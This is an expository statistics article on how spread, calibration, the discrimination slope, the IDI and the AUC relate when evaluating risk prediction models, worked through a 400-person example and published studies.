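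They also argue that adding risk factors should not change how well predictions agree with outcomes. This may not hold when a model is applied to a new population. In Whittemore's invented populations, a two-factor model calibrated to population A has a typical error (the root mean square of r − π(r)) of 8.9 percentage points in population B, while the three-factor model has an error of 5.5 points. Comparing the two models' spreads in population B would therefore mix a change in calibration with the change in discrimination.

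### How close to calibrated is close enough

The simplest kind of miscalibration moves every prediction away from the base rate, or towards it, by the same factor b:

r = π + b × [π(r) − π]

Spread is then b² × resolution. The calibration part of the Brier score is (b − 1)² × resolution, which grows much more slowly near b = 1 than the gap between spread and resolution. With b = 1.1, spread is 21% higher than resolution, while the calibration part is 1% of resolution. With b = 1.2, the figures are 44% and 4%. With b = 0.8, spread is 36% lower than resolution, and the calibration part is 4% of resolution. To keep spread within 10% of resolution, b has to be between about 0.95 and 1.05.

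In the running example, a stretch of 1.2 would be enough to turn the first model's calibrated predictions of 5, 10, 20 and 45% into 2, 8, 20 and 50%. The second model would make the same predictions if it were calibrated. The two sets of predictions would have identical histograms, although the second model's resolution is 44% higher.

A calibration check on these 400 people could also easily miss the stretch. It raises the first model's Brier score only from 0.1363 to 0.1372. Its largest error is 5 points, in the highest group, and chance alone typically moves the observed rate in that group of 100 people by about as much.

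Small stretches matter even more when researchers compare similar models, as they usually do when adding one risk factor. In Whittemore's comparison of two breast cancer models, the standard deviation of the outcome rates was 1.04 percentage points without the hormone estimate and 1.22 with it. Stretching the simpler model's predictions by 17% would give the same apparent improvement without adding any information about hormones.

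Even when miscalibration is not a uniform stretch, the standard deviation of the predicted risks can differ from that of the outcome rates by at most the square root of the calibration part. For Whittemore's two-factor model in population B, that square root is 8.9 points and the standard deviation of the outcome rates is 16.0 points, so the standard deviation of the predictions could be anywhere from about 7 to 25 points. Adding the third factor raises the standard deviation of the outcome rates by only 0.4 points, a gain far too small to detect from the spread of the predictions with a calibration error this large.

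Some medical models meet the condition closely. *Evaluating the performance of the Breast and Ovarian Analysis of Disease Incidence* tests a breast cancer model in UK Biobank, a large British health study. Each added risk factor widened the spread of predicted risks and raised the AUC, which reached 0.66 for the full model. The calibration slope, which is 1 when predictions are neither too extreme nor too moderate, was 0.99, so exaggerated predictions are unlikely to explain the wider spread.

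Papers also infer discrimination from the spread of predictions after less precise checks of calibration. *A transformer-based survival model for prediction of all-cause mortality* compares TRisk, a new model for heart failure patients, with an older one. TRisk's predictions cluster near the two ends of the scale, while the older model's cluster in the middle, and the paper takes this to imply that TRisk sorts patients in a more nuanced way. Both models' calibration curves were close to the ideal line. The conclusion is probably right, but the concordance index, a version of the AUC for survival times, is better evidence for it. TRisk's was 0.845, compared with 0.728 for the older model.

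### Widening predictions on purpose

Guthrie and Franck (2024), in *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions*, treat the spread of predictions as a goal. They measure it by the standard deviation, which they call boldness, and argue that predictions too close to the base rate are of little use for decisions. Their method shifts and stretches the predictions on the log-odds scale, where the odds are the chance of the event divided by the chance of no event. The user picks a minimum probability that the adjusted predictions are calibrated, such as 95%, and the method finds the shift and stretch that maximize boldness while meeting that minimum.

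They tried it on the predictions that FiveThirtyEight, a news site known for its statistical forecasts, made for 868 professional ice hockey games. For comparison, they simulated a forecaster that gave each home team a random probability of winning between 26% and 77%. In the table below, spread is the square of the boldness they report.

| Predictions | Range | Spread | Resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
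| FiveThirtyEight, original | 26–78% | 0.0083 | 0.015 |
| FiveThirtyEight, recalibrated | 18–84% | 0.0154 | 0.014 |
| FiveThirtyEight, widened at 95% | 10–91% | 0.0272 | 0.018 |
| Random, original | 26–77% | 0.0213 | 0.001 |
| Random, recalibrated | 51–56% | 0.0001 | 0.000 |
| Random, widened at 95% | 43–64% | 0.0034 | 0.000 |

After ordinary recalibration, spread and resolution nearly agree for both forecasters, as expected from the algebra. Before recalibration, the random forecaster has more than twice FiveThirtyEight's spread but almost no resolution. FiveThirtyEight's spread more than triples under the adjustments, but its resolution changes only slightly because the adjustments never reorder its predictions. The small changes come only from games moving between the bins used to calculate resolution.

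FiveThirtyEight's original predictions had a 99% probability of being calibrated by Guthrie and Franck's measure, but their spread was only a little over half their resolution. Chance slightly inflates the resolution in a sample of this size, though probably not by enough to explain the gap. A model can therefore pass a reasonable calibration test even when its spread is a poor guide to its discrimination.

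Guthrie and Franck's limit takes account of how much a forecaster knows. In their simulations, forecasters with more random noise in their predictions generally ended up less bold at the same 95% setting. But that setting is looser than it sounds, because the probability starts from even odds that the predictions are calibrated, and the approximation used to calculate it favours calibration more strongly as the number of games grows. With 868 games, predictions exactly at the 95% limit would fail a conventional likelihood-ratio test of calibration, with a p-value of about 0.02. This is why even the random forecaster, who knows nothing about hockey, can give some home teams a 43% chance and others 64%.

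## Discrimination slope and IDI, which read the predicted numbers

Unlike spread, the *discrimination slope* depends on outcomes. It is the average predicted risk among people who had the event minus the average among people who did not. Random predictions give a slope of about zero because the two averages are about the same. Predicting 100% for every event and 0% for every non-event gives a slope of 1.

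In the running example, the calibrated forecast gives the 80 people who fall ill an average predicted risk of (5 × 5% + 10 × 10% + 20 × 20% + 45 × 45%) / 80, or 31.88%.

| Forecast | Average risk, fell ill | Average risk, stayed well | Discrimination slope |
|---|---|---|---|
| First model, calibrated | 31.88% | 17.03% | 0.148 |
| First model, timid | 24.75% | 18.81% | 0.059 |
| First model, bold | 39.75% | 15.06% | 0.247 |
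| Second model | 29.15% | 17.71% | 0.114 |

The first three forecasts sort the 400 people into the same groups, but the bold forecast's slope is more than four times the timid one's. The second model sorts people better than the first, but its slope is lower than that of the first model's calibrated forecast.

The measure goes back to Yates. Its name comes from a straight line fitted to the predictions, with the outcome on the horizontal axis as 0 or 1. The line passes through the average predictions for the two outcomes, which are one unit apart on that axis, so its slope is the difference between the averages. Tjur (2009), in *Coefficients of Determination in Logistic Regression Models*, proposed the same quantity as the "coefficient of discrimination", a measure of how well a logistic regression explains a yes-or-no outcome. Allison (2013), in *What's the Best R-Squared for Logistic Regression?*,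 calculated it for a model of whether 753 married women were in the labour force. The average predicted probability was 0.680 for those who were and 0.422 for those who were not, a slope of 0.258. Allison was inclined to prefer it to the older measures because it is easy to calculate and makes intuitive sense.

### The slope as a covariance

A risk group contains the fraction g(r)π(r)/π of all the events and g(r)[1 − π(r)]/(1 − π) of all the non-events. Weighting the predicted risks by these fractions gives the two averages:

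average among events = Σ g(r) π(r) r / π

average among non-events = Σ g(r) [1 − π(r)] r / (1 − π)

Putting the difference over a common denominator leaves Σ g(r) π(r) r − π r̄ on top. That is the covariance of the predicted risks with the outcome rates, so

slope = covariance of r and π(r) / [π(1 − π)]

For a calibrated forecast, r and π(r) are the same, the covariance is the resolution, and the slope equals the square of Whittemore's risk-outcome correlation, ρ². Otherwise the calibration error, d, adds a second term:

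slope = ρ² + covariance of π(r) and d / [π(1 − π)]

For the first model, ρ² is 0.148 regardless of the labels. The second term is −0.089 for the timid forecast and +0.098 for the bold one. It depends only on how the errors rise or fall with the outcome rates. Adding five points to every prediction does not change the slope, and neither do errors unrelated to the outcome rates.

The slope is less sensitive to exaggeration than spread. Moving every prediction 10% further from the base rate raises spread by 21% but the slope by 10%, because the slope depends on a covariance, which includes the predicted risk once, and spread depends on a variance, which includes it twice. The slope also falls below zero if the people with the highest predictions are the least likely to fall ill. Assigning the calibrated forecast's four risks to the groups in reverse order gives a slope of −0.117 and leaves the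 spread unchanged.

### Three versions of R²

The discrimination slope is one of several measures of the share of the variation in outcomes that a model accounts for, usually called R². In an ordinary linear regression, three formulas for R² give the same answer: the variance of the predictions divided by the variance of the outcomes, one minus the mean squared error divided by the variance of the outcomes, and the squared correlation between predictions and outcomes. For predicted probabilities, the three can differ, as they do in the running example.

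| Forecast | Variance ratio | Squared-error version | Squared correlation | Slope | ρ² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model, calibrated | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 | 0.148 |
| First model, timid | 0.024 | 0.095 | 0.148 | 0.059 | 0.148 |
| First model, bold | 0.431 | 0.063 | 0.142 | 0.247 | 0.148 |
| Second model | 0.061 | 0.168 | 0.214 | 0.114 | 0.214 |

The variance ratio is the spread divided by π(1 − π), so it has all the faults of spread. The squared-error version is 1 − Brier score/[π(1 − π)]. *Is the new model better?* (2020) calls this the scaled Brier score and gives its range as 0 to 1, although predictions that score worse than the base rate get a negative value. It penalises miscalibration in either direction, so it is a fair overall score but does not measure discrimination alone. The squared correlation comes closest to ρ², because shifting or evenly stretching the predictions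 does not change it.

Allison reports Tjur's proof that the slope is the arithmetic mean of two R² measures, the variance ratio and the squared-error version, and the geometric mean of the variance ratio and the squared correlation. The arithmetic mean relation holds whenever the average prediction equals the base rate, as it does in the table. For the bold forecast, the slope is (0.431 + 0.063) / 2 = 0.247. The bold forecast's exaggeration raises the variance ratio by 0.283 compared with the calibrated forecast and lowers the squared-error version by only 0.085, so the slope goes up.

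Teaching material sometimes treats these measures as one quantity. For example, slides from a University of Washington course, SISCR (2017), equate the difference between the two average risks, Yates's slope, the variance ratio and R². In the course's data, the average risk was 0.391 for cases and 0.069 for controls, a difference of 0.322. These measures are equal for a calibrated model, but for the bold forecast they range from 0.063 to 0.431.

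### From the slope to the IDI

Medical researchers mostly encounter the discrimination slope when they compare two models. In *Evaluating the added predictive ability of a new marker*, Pencina, D'Agostino and colleagues (2008) wanted a measure that would respond more readily than the AUC to a new risk factor. They cite a study in which a set of new blood markers raised the AUC of a heart disease model only from 0.76 to 0.77. One of their proposals was the *integrated discrimination improvement* (IDI), the new model's discrimination slope minus the old model's.

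They derived it from sensitivity, the share of events whose predicted risk is above a given cut-off. A predicted risk of 45% is above 45% of the possible cut-offs between 0 and 1, so averaging sensitivity over every cut-off gives the average predicted risk among events. The same calculation for non-events gives the average false-positive rate. The slope is the average sensitivity minus the average false-positive rate.

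This also explains the bold forecast's high slope. The forecast raises the highest group's predicted risk from 45% to 65%, which puts its members above every cut-off in between. The group contains 56% of the events and 17% of the non-events. Across that fifth of the cut-offs, sensitivity therefore rises by 56 percentage points and the false-positive rate by 17, which adds 0.078 to the slope. Lowering the other groups' predictions adds another 0.020. A doctor who replaced the calibrated forecast with the bold one would record an IDI of 0.098 without learning anything new about any patient.

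That IDI is large compared with those in real studies. Pencina and colleagues calculated the IDI for 3,264 people in the Framingham study of heart disease, 183 of whom had a first coronary event within ten years. Adding HDL cholesterol to a model that already included age, sex, blood pressure and other factors raised the AUC from 0.762 to 0.774, which was not statistically significant (p = 0.092). The IDI was 0.009 (p = 0.008). Pencina and colleagues took this as a sign that the AUC alone could miss a useful marker.

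The old model's slope was 0.063, so the IDI was about 14% of it. A researcher could have produced the same IDI without measuring HDL cholesterol, by moving all the old model's predictions 14% further from the average. Exaggeration probably did not produce the IDI in Framingham, because the researchers fitted and tested both models on the same data, and HDL cholesterol was strongly associated with coronary events in the model. But the example shows that a small exaggeration can match a typical IDI.

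The IDI's p-value can also be unreliable. Enserro and Miller (2025), in *Improving the Estimation of Prediction Increment Measures in Logistic and Survival Analysis*, cite simulations by Kerr and colleagues in which the usual formula underestimated the IDI's standard error and the usual test was not valid when the new marker was useless. In their own simulations, confidence intervals based on the normal distribution worked only for strong markers. They recommend bootstrap intervals, calculated by recomputing the measure on many random resamples of the data.

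Near the end of the paper, Pencina and colleagues acknowledge that the slope "suffers from the drawback of being dependent on model calibration" and that this might affect the IDI. They suggest multiplying each prediction by a "calibration factor", the observed event rate divided by the average predicted risk, which they say will often substantially reduce the problem. It does so when a model overstates everyone's risk in the same proportion. In the running example, the factor is 1 for every forecast, so multiplying by it doesn't change the slopes.

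When two models are both calibrated, the IDI equals the difference between their Brier scores divided by π(1 − π). Cook (2018), in *Quantifying the added value of new biomarkers*, gives this equality and recommends the IDI only for calibrated models. The equality is a common description of the IDI, but it can mislead when a model is miscalibrated. For the calibrated and bold forecasts, the scaled Brier difference is (0.13625 − 0.14990) / 0.16, or −0.085, while the IDI is +0.098. The signs differ because the bold forecast's miscalibration worsens its Brier score but raises the IDI.

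### Two quantities with one name

Whittemore also recommends the IDI, calling it and the Brier score more useful than the AUC for measuring what a model gains from an extra risk factor. Whittemore attributes the IDI to Pencina and colleagues, but their formula averages the predicted risks, while Whittemore's averages the outcome rates π(r). Whittemore subtracts the average π(r) among people who did not have the event from the average among those who did, and notes that the result, ρ², has been called "Integrated Discrimination". Whittemore's IDI is the difference in ρ² between two models.

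The two versions of the IDI are equal if both models are calibrated. If not, they can disagree about which model is better. When the second model replaces the first model's calibrated forecast, Whittemore's IDI is 0.214 − 0.148, or +0.065, and the commonly used IDI is 0.114 − 0.148, or −0.034. Whittemore's version gives the right answer, since the second model separates people better.

A reader who followed Whittemore's recommendation but used the formula from Pencina and colleagues would be using a measure based on how the assigned risks vary, the kind Whittemore warns against a few pages earlier. Whittemore's version requires the extra step of first estimating the outcome rate in each risk group.

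### Improving on the true model

*A note on the evaluation of novel biomarkers* (Hilden and Gerds, 2014) is the best-known criticism of the IDI. Hilden and Gerds used real cancer data and simulations to compare the IDI and the related net reclassification improvement (NRI) with the AUC and the Brier score. They found that poor calibration could make a model look better on the IDI and NRI. In one simulation, they knew the model that had generated the data, which is by definition the best possible model, yet they could still appear to improve on it without adding any measured information. They argue that nobody can artificially improve the AUC or the Brier score in this way, by accident or on purpose.

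The algebra shows why this is possible for the IDI. The slope is a sum over the risk groups:

slope = Σ g(r) × r × [π(r) − π] / [π(1 − π)]

Each group's contribution is a straight line in its prediction r. For a group with an outcome rate above the base rate, the contribution rises until r reaches 100%, and for a group below the base rate, it rises as r falls to 0%. The contribution therefore doesn't generally peak at r = π(r), where the prediction equals the group's outcome rate, so the IDI is not proper, unlike the Brier score. As *Weighted Brier Score* (2024) puts it, "a worse model may appear better".

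In Whittemore's population B, the true risks run from 2% to 74% around an average of 10%, and a perfect model has a slope of 0.314. Moving each risk 20% further from the average gives predictions from 0.4% to 86.8%, all still possible probabilities, and raises the slope to 0.377. This apparent improvement of 0.063 over the perfect model is about twice the 0.029 that a researcher would gain by starting with the two-factor model and measuring both of the factors it leaves out.

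Exaggerated predictions can raise the discrimination slope even when discrimination falls. Suppose a forecaster in the running example predicts a risk of 0% for the three lower groups and 80% for the highest group. The average prediction is still 20%. Because the forecaster no longer distinguishes between the three lower groups, resolution falls from 0.0238 to 0.0208. The Brier score is 0.18, worse than predicting the base rate for everyone. The slope, however, rises from 0.148 to 0.313.

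### The reply from the IDI's defenders

Leening, Steyerberg and colleagues, including Pencina, who had proposed the IDI, replied to Hilden and Gerds in *Net reclassification improvement and integrated discrimination improvement require calibrated models* (2014). According to Enserro and Miller, Leening's group argued that any model fitted by maximum likelihood, the standard method, has the right average prediction, so Hilden and Gerds's example does not apply to it. They also said that researchers should make sure their models are calibrated before judging what a new marker adds.

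The first argument is too weak as it stands. All the forecasts in the running example have the right average, but their discrimination slopes still range from 0.059 to 0.247 for the same groups.

Logistic regression guarantees more than the right average, though. On the data used to fit it, a logistic model can't be improved by uniformly stretching or shrinking its predictions on the log-odds scale, because the fitting would already have made any such improvement. *A calibration hierarchy for risk models was defined* (2016) calls this level of calibration "weak", meaning that the average prediction and the average prediction effects are both correct. Weak calibration would exclude the bold and timid forecasts. A logistic regression fitted to the 400 people, with group number (1 to 4) as the only predictor, would predict risks of about 4, 10, 23 and 43%. Its discrimination slope would be 0.144,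 very close to the calibrated forecast's 0.148. For models of this kind, tested on the data that produced them, the defenders are mostly right and the IDI is a reasonable measure of discrimination.

The guarantee no longer holds when researchers apply the models to new people, which is the most important test. Whittemore's two-factor and three-factor models are both perfectly calibrated in population A. If researchers use them in population B, each model's average prediction still matches the base rate, so checking the average would not reveal a problem. But the two-factor model's predictions are only 44% as far from the average as the outcome rates are, and the three-factor model's are 67% as far.

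| In population B | Two-factor model | Three-factor model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slope from predicted risks | 0.127 | 0.200 | 0.073 |
| Slope from outcome rates (ρ²) | 0.286 | 0.300 | 0.014 |

The commonly used IDI is 0.073, five times the improvement in discrimination. Most of it arises because adding the third factor makes the predictions less tightly clustered around the average risk. This benefits patients in population B, but researchers could get the same benefit more easily by correcting the two-factor model's predictions for that population, without measuring the third factor in anyone.

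Overfitting causes a similar problem, since a model fitted to a small sample tends to give predictions that are too extreme for new patients. The closest evidence at hand concerns the NRI. In *Net Reclassification Index*, Pepe, Janes and colleagues (2013) fitted logistic regressions to 419 simulated patients and tested them on 9,581 others. Adding four useless markers produced a significantly positive category-free NRI in 62 of 100 repetitions, while the change in AUC was never significantly positive.

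The opposite error is also possible. Chipman and Braun (2016) found in *Simpson's paradox in the integrated discrimination improvement* that adding a predictive factor to a well-calibrated model can make the overall IDI negative. Apart from chance, this couldn't happen if both models were calibrated in every risk group, because extra information cannot lower resolution. The usual checks of overall calibration must therefore miss errors that affect the IDI.

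The two sides disagree less than their titles suggest. Hilden and Gerds object to a measure that a miscalibrated model can inflate, and Leening and colleagues agree that it needs calibrated models. They differ on whether researchers can be relied on to check calibration. Cook reports that Leening and colleagues also suggest that anyone studying a single marker in a new population may need to recalibrate both models first.

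Pencina, Fine and D'Agostino (2016), who defend the IDI, show in *Discrimination slope and integrated discrimination improvement* that a simple recalibration makes the discrimination slope equal to the scaled Brier score. They still consider the slope an attractive measure for analysts who allow for its sensitivity to calibration. But they find that correcting the average prediction and the overall degree of exaggeration is not enough to fix some forms of miscalibration.

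## AUC, which reads only the order of the predictions

The AUC is the chance that a random person who had the event has a higher predicted risk than a random person who did not, with ties counted as half. Unlike the discrimination slope, it does not depend on how much higher one prediction is than the other, so a forecaster cannot raise it by making the predictions more extreme without changing their order.

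### Counting pairs

In the running example, 80 people fall ill and 320 stay well, which gives 80 × 320 = 25,600 pairs of one ill and one well person. From lowest to highest predicted risk, the first model's four groups contain 5, 10, 20 and 45 people who fall ill, and 95, 90, 80 and 55 who stay well. Each ill person in the highest group has a higher predicted risk than every well person in the three groups below, which gives 45 × 265 = 11,925 correctly ordered pairs. The third group adds 20 × 185 = 3,700 and the second adds 10 × 95 = 950, for a total of 16,575. Another 5,450 pairs are tied because both people are in the same group, and each tie counts as half a pair, which adds 2,725. The AUC is (16,575 + 2,725) / 25,600, or 0.754.

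This calculation uses the order of the groups but not their predicted risks. The calibrated, timid and bold forecasts put the groups in the same order, so all three have an AUC of 0.754. The same count for the second model gives 20,600 out of 25,600, or 0.805. The AUC therefore ranks the second model above the first, as resolution does, whatever risks the first model's forecaster assigns to its groups.

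Whittemore states that a model has the same AUC as a calibrated model whenever its predicted risks rank the groups in the same order as the outcome rates do. The AUC therefore avoids the error that affected the IDI in Whittemore's population B. The two-factor and three-factor models rank the groups in that population correctly, so their AUCs of 0.806 and 0.821 are the same as they would be after a correction for population B.

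The rule holds only if the groups keep distinct predictions as well as the same order. Rounding the timid forecast to the nearest ten points merges two of its groups and lowers the AUC from 0.754 to 0.734.

### A formula that holds for calibrated forecasts

The AUC also has a formula in terms of outcome rates. Suppose two people are drawn at random from the population, the first from a group with outcome rate a and the second from a group with a lower rate b. The chance that the first falls ill and the second stays well is a(1 − b), and the chance of the reverse is b(1 − a). The difference is a − b.

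Averaged over all random pairs, a − b becomes D, the mean absolute difference between two randomly drawn outcome rates. The sum of the two chances averages 2π(1 − π), the chance that exactly one of two random people falls ill. So among pairs of one ill and one well person, the share in the right order minus the share in the wrong order is D / [2π(1 − π)]. With ties split equally, these shares are AUC and 1 − AUC, which gives

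AUC = 1/2 + D / [4π(1 − π)]

For the first model, the six differences between groups are 5, 10, 15, 25, 35 and 40 percentage points, which total 130. Each pair of groups occurs in two of the 16 equally likely draws, so D is 2 × 130 / 16 = 16.25 points. The AUC is 0.5 + 0.1625 / 0.64, or 0.754, as before.

The derivation assumes that the predictions rank the groups in the order of their outcome rates. It does not assume calibration, because D is calculated from the outcome rates. If the forecast is calibrated, however, an analyst can calculate D from the predicted risks without knowing who fell ill.

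Stern (2021), in *Interpretation of the Area Under the ROC Curve for Risk Prediction Models*, uses this approach and proposes interpreting the AUC as a measure of how widely a model's predicted risks are spread. For example, risks spread evenly between 0 and 2% give an AUC of 0.668, while risks spread evenly between 49 and 51% give only 0.507, because the same absolute differences raise the AUC more when the average risk is low. For evenly spread risks, D is 1.15 times the standard deviation, which gives the factor of about 0.28 in Stern's approximate formula. *Alternatives to the ROC Curve AUC and C-statistic for Risk Prediction Models* (2023) found that the factor varied only from 0.271 to 0.289 across a family of more realistic distributions with the same range of standard deviations.

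Stern's interpretation depends on calibration. With predicted risks in place of outcome rates, the formula gives the AUC the model would have if its predictions were calibrated. When they are miscalibrated, this implied AUC can be very different from the actual one.

| Forecast | Actual AUC | AUC implied by the predictions |
|---|---|---|
| First model, calibrated | 0.754 | 0.754 |
| First model, timid | 0.754 | 0.602 |
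| First model, bold | 0.754 | 0.891 |
| Second model | 0.805 | 0.664 |

The implied AUC has the same fault as spread, and it ranks the second model below both the bold and the calibrated forecasts. In Whittemore's population B, the implied AUC rises by 0.078 from the two-factor model to the three-factor model (0.636 to 0.714), but the actual AUC rises by 0.015.

The Gini index can cause the same confusion, because the name covers two measures. Machine learning researchers usually mean 2 × AUC − 1, which depends on the outcomes. Economists mean D / (2π), which measures the inequality of a set of numbers, and insurers sometimes apply it to the predictions alone. *Model selection with Gini indices under auto-calibration* (2022) proves that the two versions rank models identically if the models are calibrated. For a calibrated forecast, the economists' index is always 1 − π times 2 × AUC − 1,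 and the first model's values are 0.406 and 0.508. The exaggeration in the bold forecast raises the economists' index to 0.625 but leaves 2 × AUC − 1 at 0.508.

### Using the gap to detect miscalibration

The gap between the actual and implied AUCs misleads anyone who takes the implied value at face value, but it is also a sign of miscalibration. Sadatsafavi, Saha-Chaudhuri and Petkau (2022), in *Model-Based ROC Curve*, used it to build a test for miscalibration. A ROC curve plots the share of events above a cut-off against the share of non-events above it, for every possible cut-off, and the AUC is the area under the curve. Sadatsafavi and colleagues draw a second curve from the predictions alone, counting a person with a predicted risk of 30% as three-tenths of an event and seven-tenths of a non-event, whatever the outcome. The area under this *model-based* ROC curve is the implied AUC.

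If a model is calibrated, its actual and model-based ROC curves match apart from chance variation. Sadatsafavi and colleagues illustrate this with a single-predictor model that has an AUC of 0.740. They apply it to a new population in which the predictor has the same distribution but half the effect. The actual AUC falls to 0.641 while the model-based curve stays the same, and this gap shows that the model is no longer calibrated. If the predictor instead varies less in the new population but has the same effect, both AUCs fall to 0.641, because the mix of people has changed but the model is still calibrated.

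The implied AUC can be higher or lower than the actual AUC. The preprint *Model-based ROC (mROC) curve* (2020) uses an example in which true risks are spread evenly between 0 and 1. One model predicts the true risk p, another predicts its square root, which is too high, and a third predicts p², which is too low. All three rank people identically and have an AUC of 0.833. Their implied AUCs, calculated with the preprint's formulas, are 0.833, 0.800 and 0.875 respectively, so the model that overstates everyone's risk looks worse than it is.

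Comparing only the areas can miss miscalibration. Suppose a forecaster predicts 1, 14, 24 and 41% for the running example's groups. The average is still 20% and D is still 16.25 points, so the implied AUC is still correct at 0.754, although every prediction is 4 points out. Delong and Wüthrich make the same point about a related calibration measure used in insurance, which can be zero for a miscalibrated model because it adds up the signed differences between two curves. Sadatsafavi and colleagues avoid the problem by adding up the absolute differences between the actual and model-based curves, so that gaps in opposite directions can't cancel.

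Even the full curves can fail to reveal an error that multiplies everyone's odds by the same factor. Doubling the odds in the first model's calibrated predictions changes 5, 10, 20 and 45% to about 10, 18, 33 and 62%. The average prediction rises to 31%, far above the base rate, but the implied AUC is 0.753, almost the same as the actual 0.754. Sadatsafavi and colleagues noticed this in their simulations, where such an error left the two curves very close together.

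They therefore also check the average prediction. They prove that if the average prediction equals the base rate and the two curves are identical, the model is calibrated in every risk group. Their test simulates many sets of outcomes from the predicted risks to estimate how large both discrepancies would be by chance if the model were calibrated. Unlike most calibration tests, it doesn't require dividing people into risk groups. In one simulation with 1,000 people and an S-shaped calibration error, it detected the error more than 99% of the time. A standard test designed to detect only a wrong average or a uniform stretch detected it 22% of the time.

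They also tried the method on patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, a lung disease with periodic flare-ups. They developed models on 1,074 patients in one trial and tested them on 832 in another. Their model for any flare-up within six months overestimated the risk, and its actual ROC curve in the second trial differed clearly from the model-based one (p < 0.001). For severe flare-ups, the actual AUC was 0.69 in both trials, and the implied AUC in the second was 0.707. The test showed no significant miscalibration (p = 0.20), but only 73 patients in the second trial had a severe flare-up, so it could easily have missed a moderate error.

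Sadatsafavi and colleagues attribute the first model's weaker discrimination in the second trial to miscalibration, but correcting the predicted risks usually wouldn't restore the lost AUC. In their illustration with the weakened predictor, the AUC of 0.641 reflects how well the model separates people in the new population. Replacing each prediction with the right outcome rate would keep everyone in the same order, so the AUC would stay the same. The correction would close the gap between the model-based and actual ROC curves by lowering the model-based one.

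### When miscalibration changes the order

Some calibration errors change the order of the groups and lower the AUC. Suppose a forecaster in the running example predicts 20% for the group with an outcome rate of 10%, and 10% for the group with an outcome rate of 20%. This could happen if a model's predicted risk rose steadily with body weight, when underweight people have a higher risk than people of normal weight. An ill person in the group with the 20% outcome rate now has a lower predicted risk than a well person in the group with the 10% outcome rate. The number of correctly ordered pairs falls by 1,000, and the AUC falls from 0.754 to 0.715. Resolution is unchanged at 0.02375, since the four groups still contain the same people.

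In general, putting two groups in the wrong order lowers the AUC by

g₁ g₂ × |π₁ − π₂| / [π(1 − π)]

where g₁ and g₂ are the groups' shares of all cases and π₁ and π₂ are their outcome rates. Giving them the same prediction costs half as much. For any set of groups, the AUC is highest when the predictions follow the order of the outcome rates. Miscalibration can therefore make the AUC understate how well a model separates people, but it can never make the AUC overstate it, as it can with spread or the discrimination slope.

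AUC can greatly understate a model's discrimination when the model is miscalibrated differently for different kinds of people. Suppose two hospitals each have two groups of 100 patients, with outcome rates of 10% and 30%. The model correctly predicts 10% and 30% at the first hospital, but predicts 35% and 60% at the second. The AUC is 0.656 within each hospital, but 0.578 across all 400 patients.

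The loss comes from comparisons between hospitals. Half of the pairs of one ill and one well patient come from the same hospital, and the model orders these as well as before, with an AUC of 0.656. In the other half, the patient from the second hospital always has the higher prediction. Both hospitals have the same base rate, so this ordering is right exactly half the time, which gives an AUC of 0.5. The pooled AUC is the average of the two.

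The pooled AUC of 0.578 is accurate for the raw predictions. A national programme that used them to choose the 200 patients at highest risk would take everyone from the second hospital and nobody from the first. But 0.578 understates how well the model sorts patients into groups. A calibrated model whose groups had outcome rates of 14% and 26% at both hospitals would have a higher AUC, 0.594, even though its resolution would be only 0.0036, compared with 0.01 for the miscalibrated model. A researcher can avoid this error by calculating the AUC separately for each hospital, or by correcting each hospital's predictions before pooling them.

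### Hand's objection

The AUC has another problem, which arises even for perfectly calibrated models. *Measuring classifier performance* (Hand, 2009) argues that the AUC weights errors differently for each model.

Suppose that treating a person who would have stayed well incurs a loss of t, and failing to treat a person who falls ill incurs a loss of 1 − t. For a group with outcome rate π(r), treating everyone gives an average loss of t × [1 − π(r)] per person, and treating nobody gives (1 − t) × π(r). Treating everyone gives the smaller loss if π(r) is greater than t. A doctor with t = 5% regards a missed case as 19 times as bad as a needless treatment, while one with t = 50% regards them as equally bad.

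Researchers often don't know the right value of t, so it is natural to average the lowest achievable cost over many values. Hand shows that the AUC amounts to an average of this kind:

average cost = 2π(1 − π) × (1 − AUC)

The values of t in this average, however, come from the model's own distribution of risks. For the first model in the running example, they are 5, 10, 20 and 45%, which amounts to counting a missed case as 19, 9, 4 or 1.2 times as bad as a needless treatment. For the second, they are 2, 8, 20 and 50%, or 49, 11.5, 4 and 1 times as bad. But how bad a missed case is depends on the disease and its treatment, not on the model. Hand compares using the AUC to measuring two people's heights with rulers whose units depend on the heights.

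The remedy is to use the same values of t for every model. If every t between 0 and 1 has equal weight, the average cost of a calibrated model is half its precision loss, which is 0.068 for the first model and 0.063 for the second. Resolution therefore satisfies Hand's requirement. Hand's own score, the H measure, also uses a fixed weighting but gives more weight to values of t near 50%.

The choice of weights can change which model ranks first. Suppose that one calibrated model gives three-quarters of people a risk of 15% and the rest a risk of 35%, while another has four equal groups with risks of 10, 17, 23 and 30%. The second has the higher AUC, 0.629 compared with 0.617, but the first has the higher resolution, 0.0075 compared with 0.0055. A doctor with t = 32% would prefer the first model, because only it gives anyone a risk high enough to treat. A doctor with t = 12% would prefer the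 second, because only it gives anyone a risk low enough to leave untreated.

Delong and Wüthrich extend Hand's objection from yes-or-no events to other quantities, such as the cost of insurance claims. They consider calibrated predictions and prove that the economists' version of the Gini index, multiplied by the average outcome, is the sum of two parts. The first is a discrimination part like the one in the Brier score, but its loss function gives more weight to the values where the model makes more predictions, so the function differs from model to model. The second is half the average absolute distance between the predictions and the overall average. This part does not come from a loss function suited to forecasts of an average. In one of their examples, two sets of predictions both average 10. The first has a variance of 335 and a Gini index of 0.21, while the second has a variance of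 43 and a Gini index of 0.26, so the first discriminates better by variance and the second by the Gini index.

They also show when the objection makes no difference. The *Lorenz curve* of a set of risks lists people from lowest to highest risk and plots the running share of the total risk. If two models are calibrated and one's Lorenz curve is never above the other's, that model is at least as good on the Gini index and on every loss function suited to averages. The running totals compared earlier for the two models in the running example are points on these curves, and the curves don't cross, so the objection makes no difference there. Delong and Wüthrich expect the curves to cross in most real comparisons. Hand likewise cites a study of ten datasets in which only one had a classifier that was best at every cut-off.

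### What can be said for AUC

Flach, Hernández-Orallo and Ferri (2011), in *A Coherent Interpretation of AUC as a Measure of Aggregated Classification Performance*, point out that Hand's objection doesn't apply to the AUC's usual meaning, the chance that a random ill person has a higher predicted risk than a random well person. That chance doesn't depend on how harmful each kind of error is, so it means the same thing for every model. The objection applies only when researchers use the AUC to summarise how much harm a model's decisions would cause.

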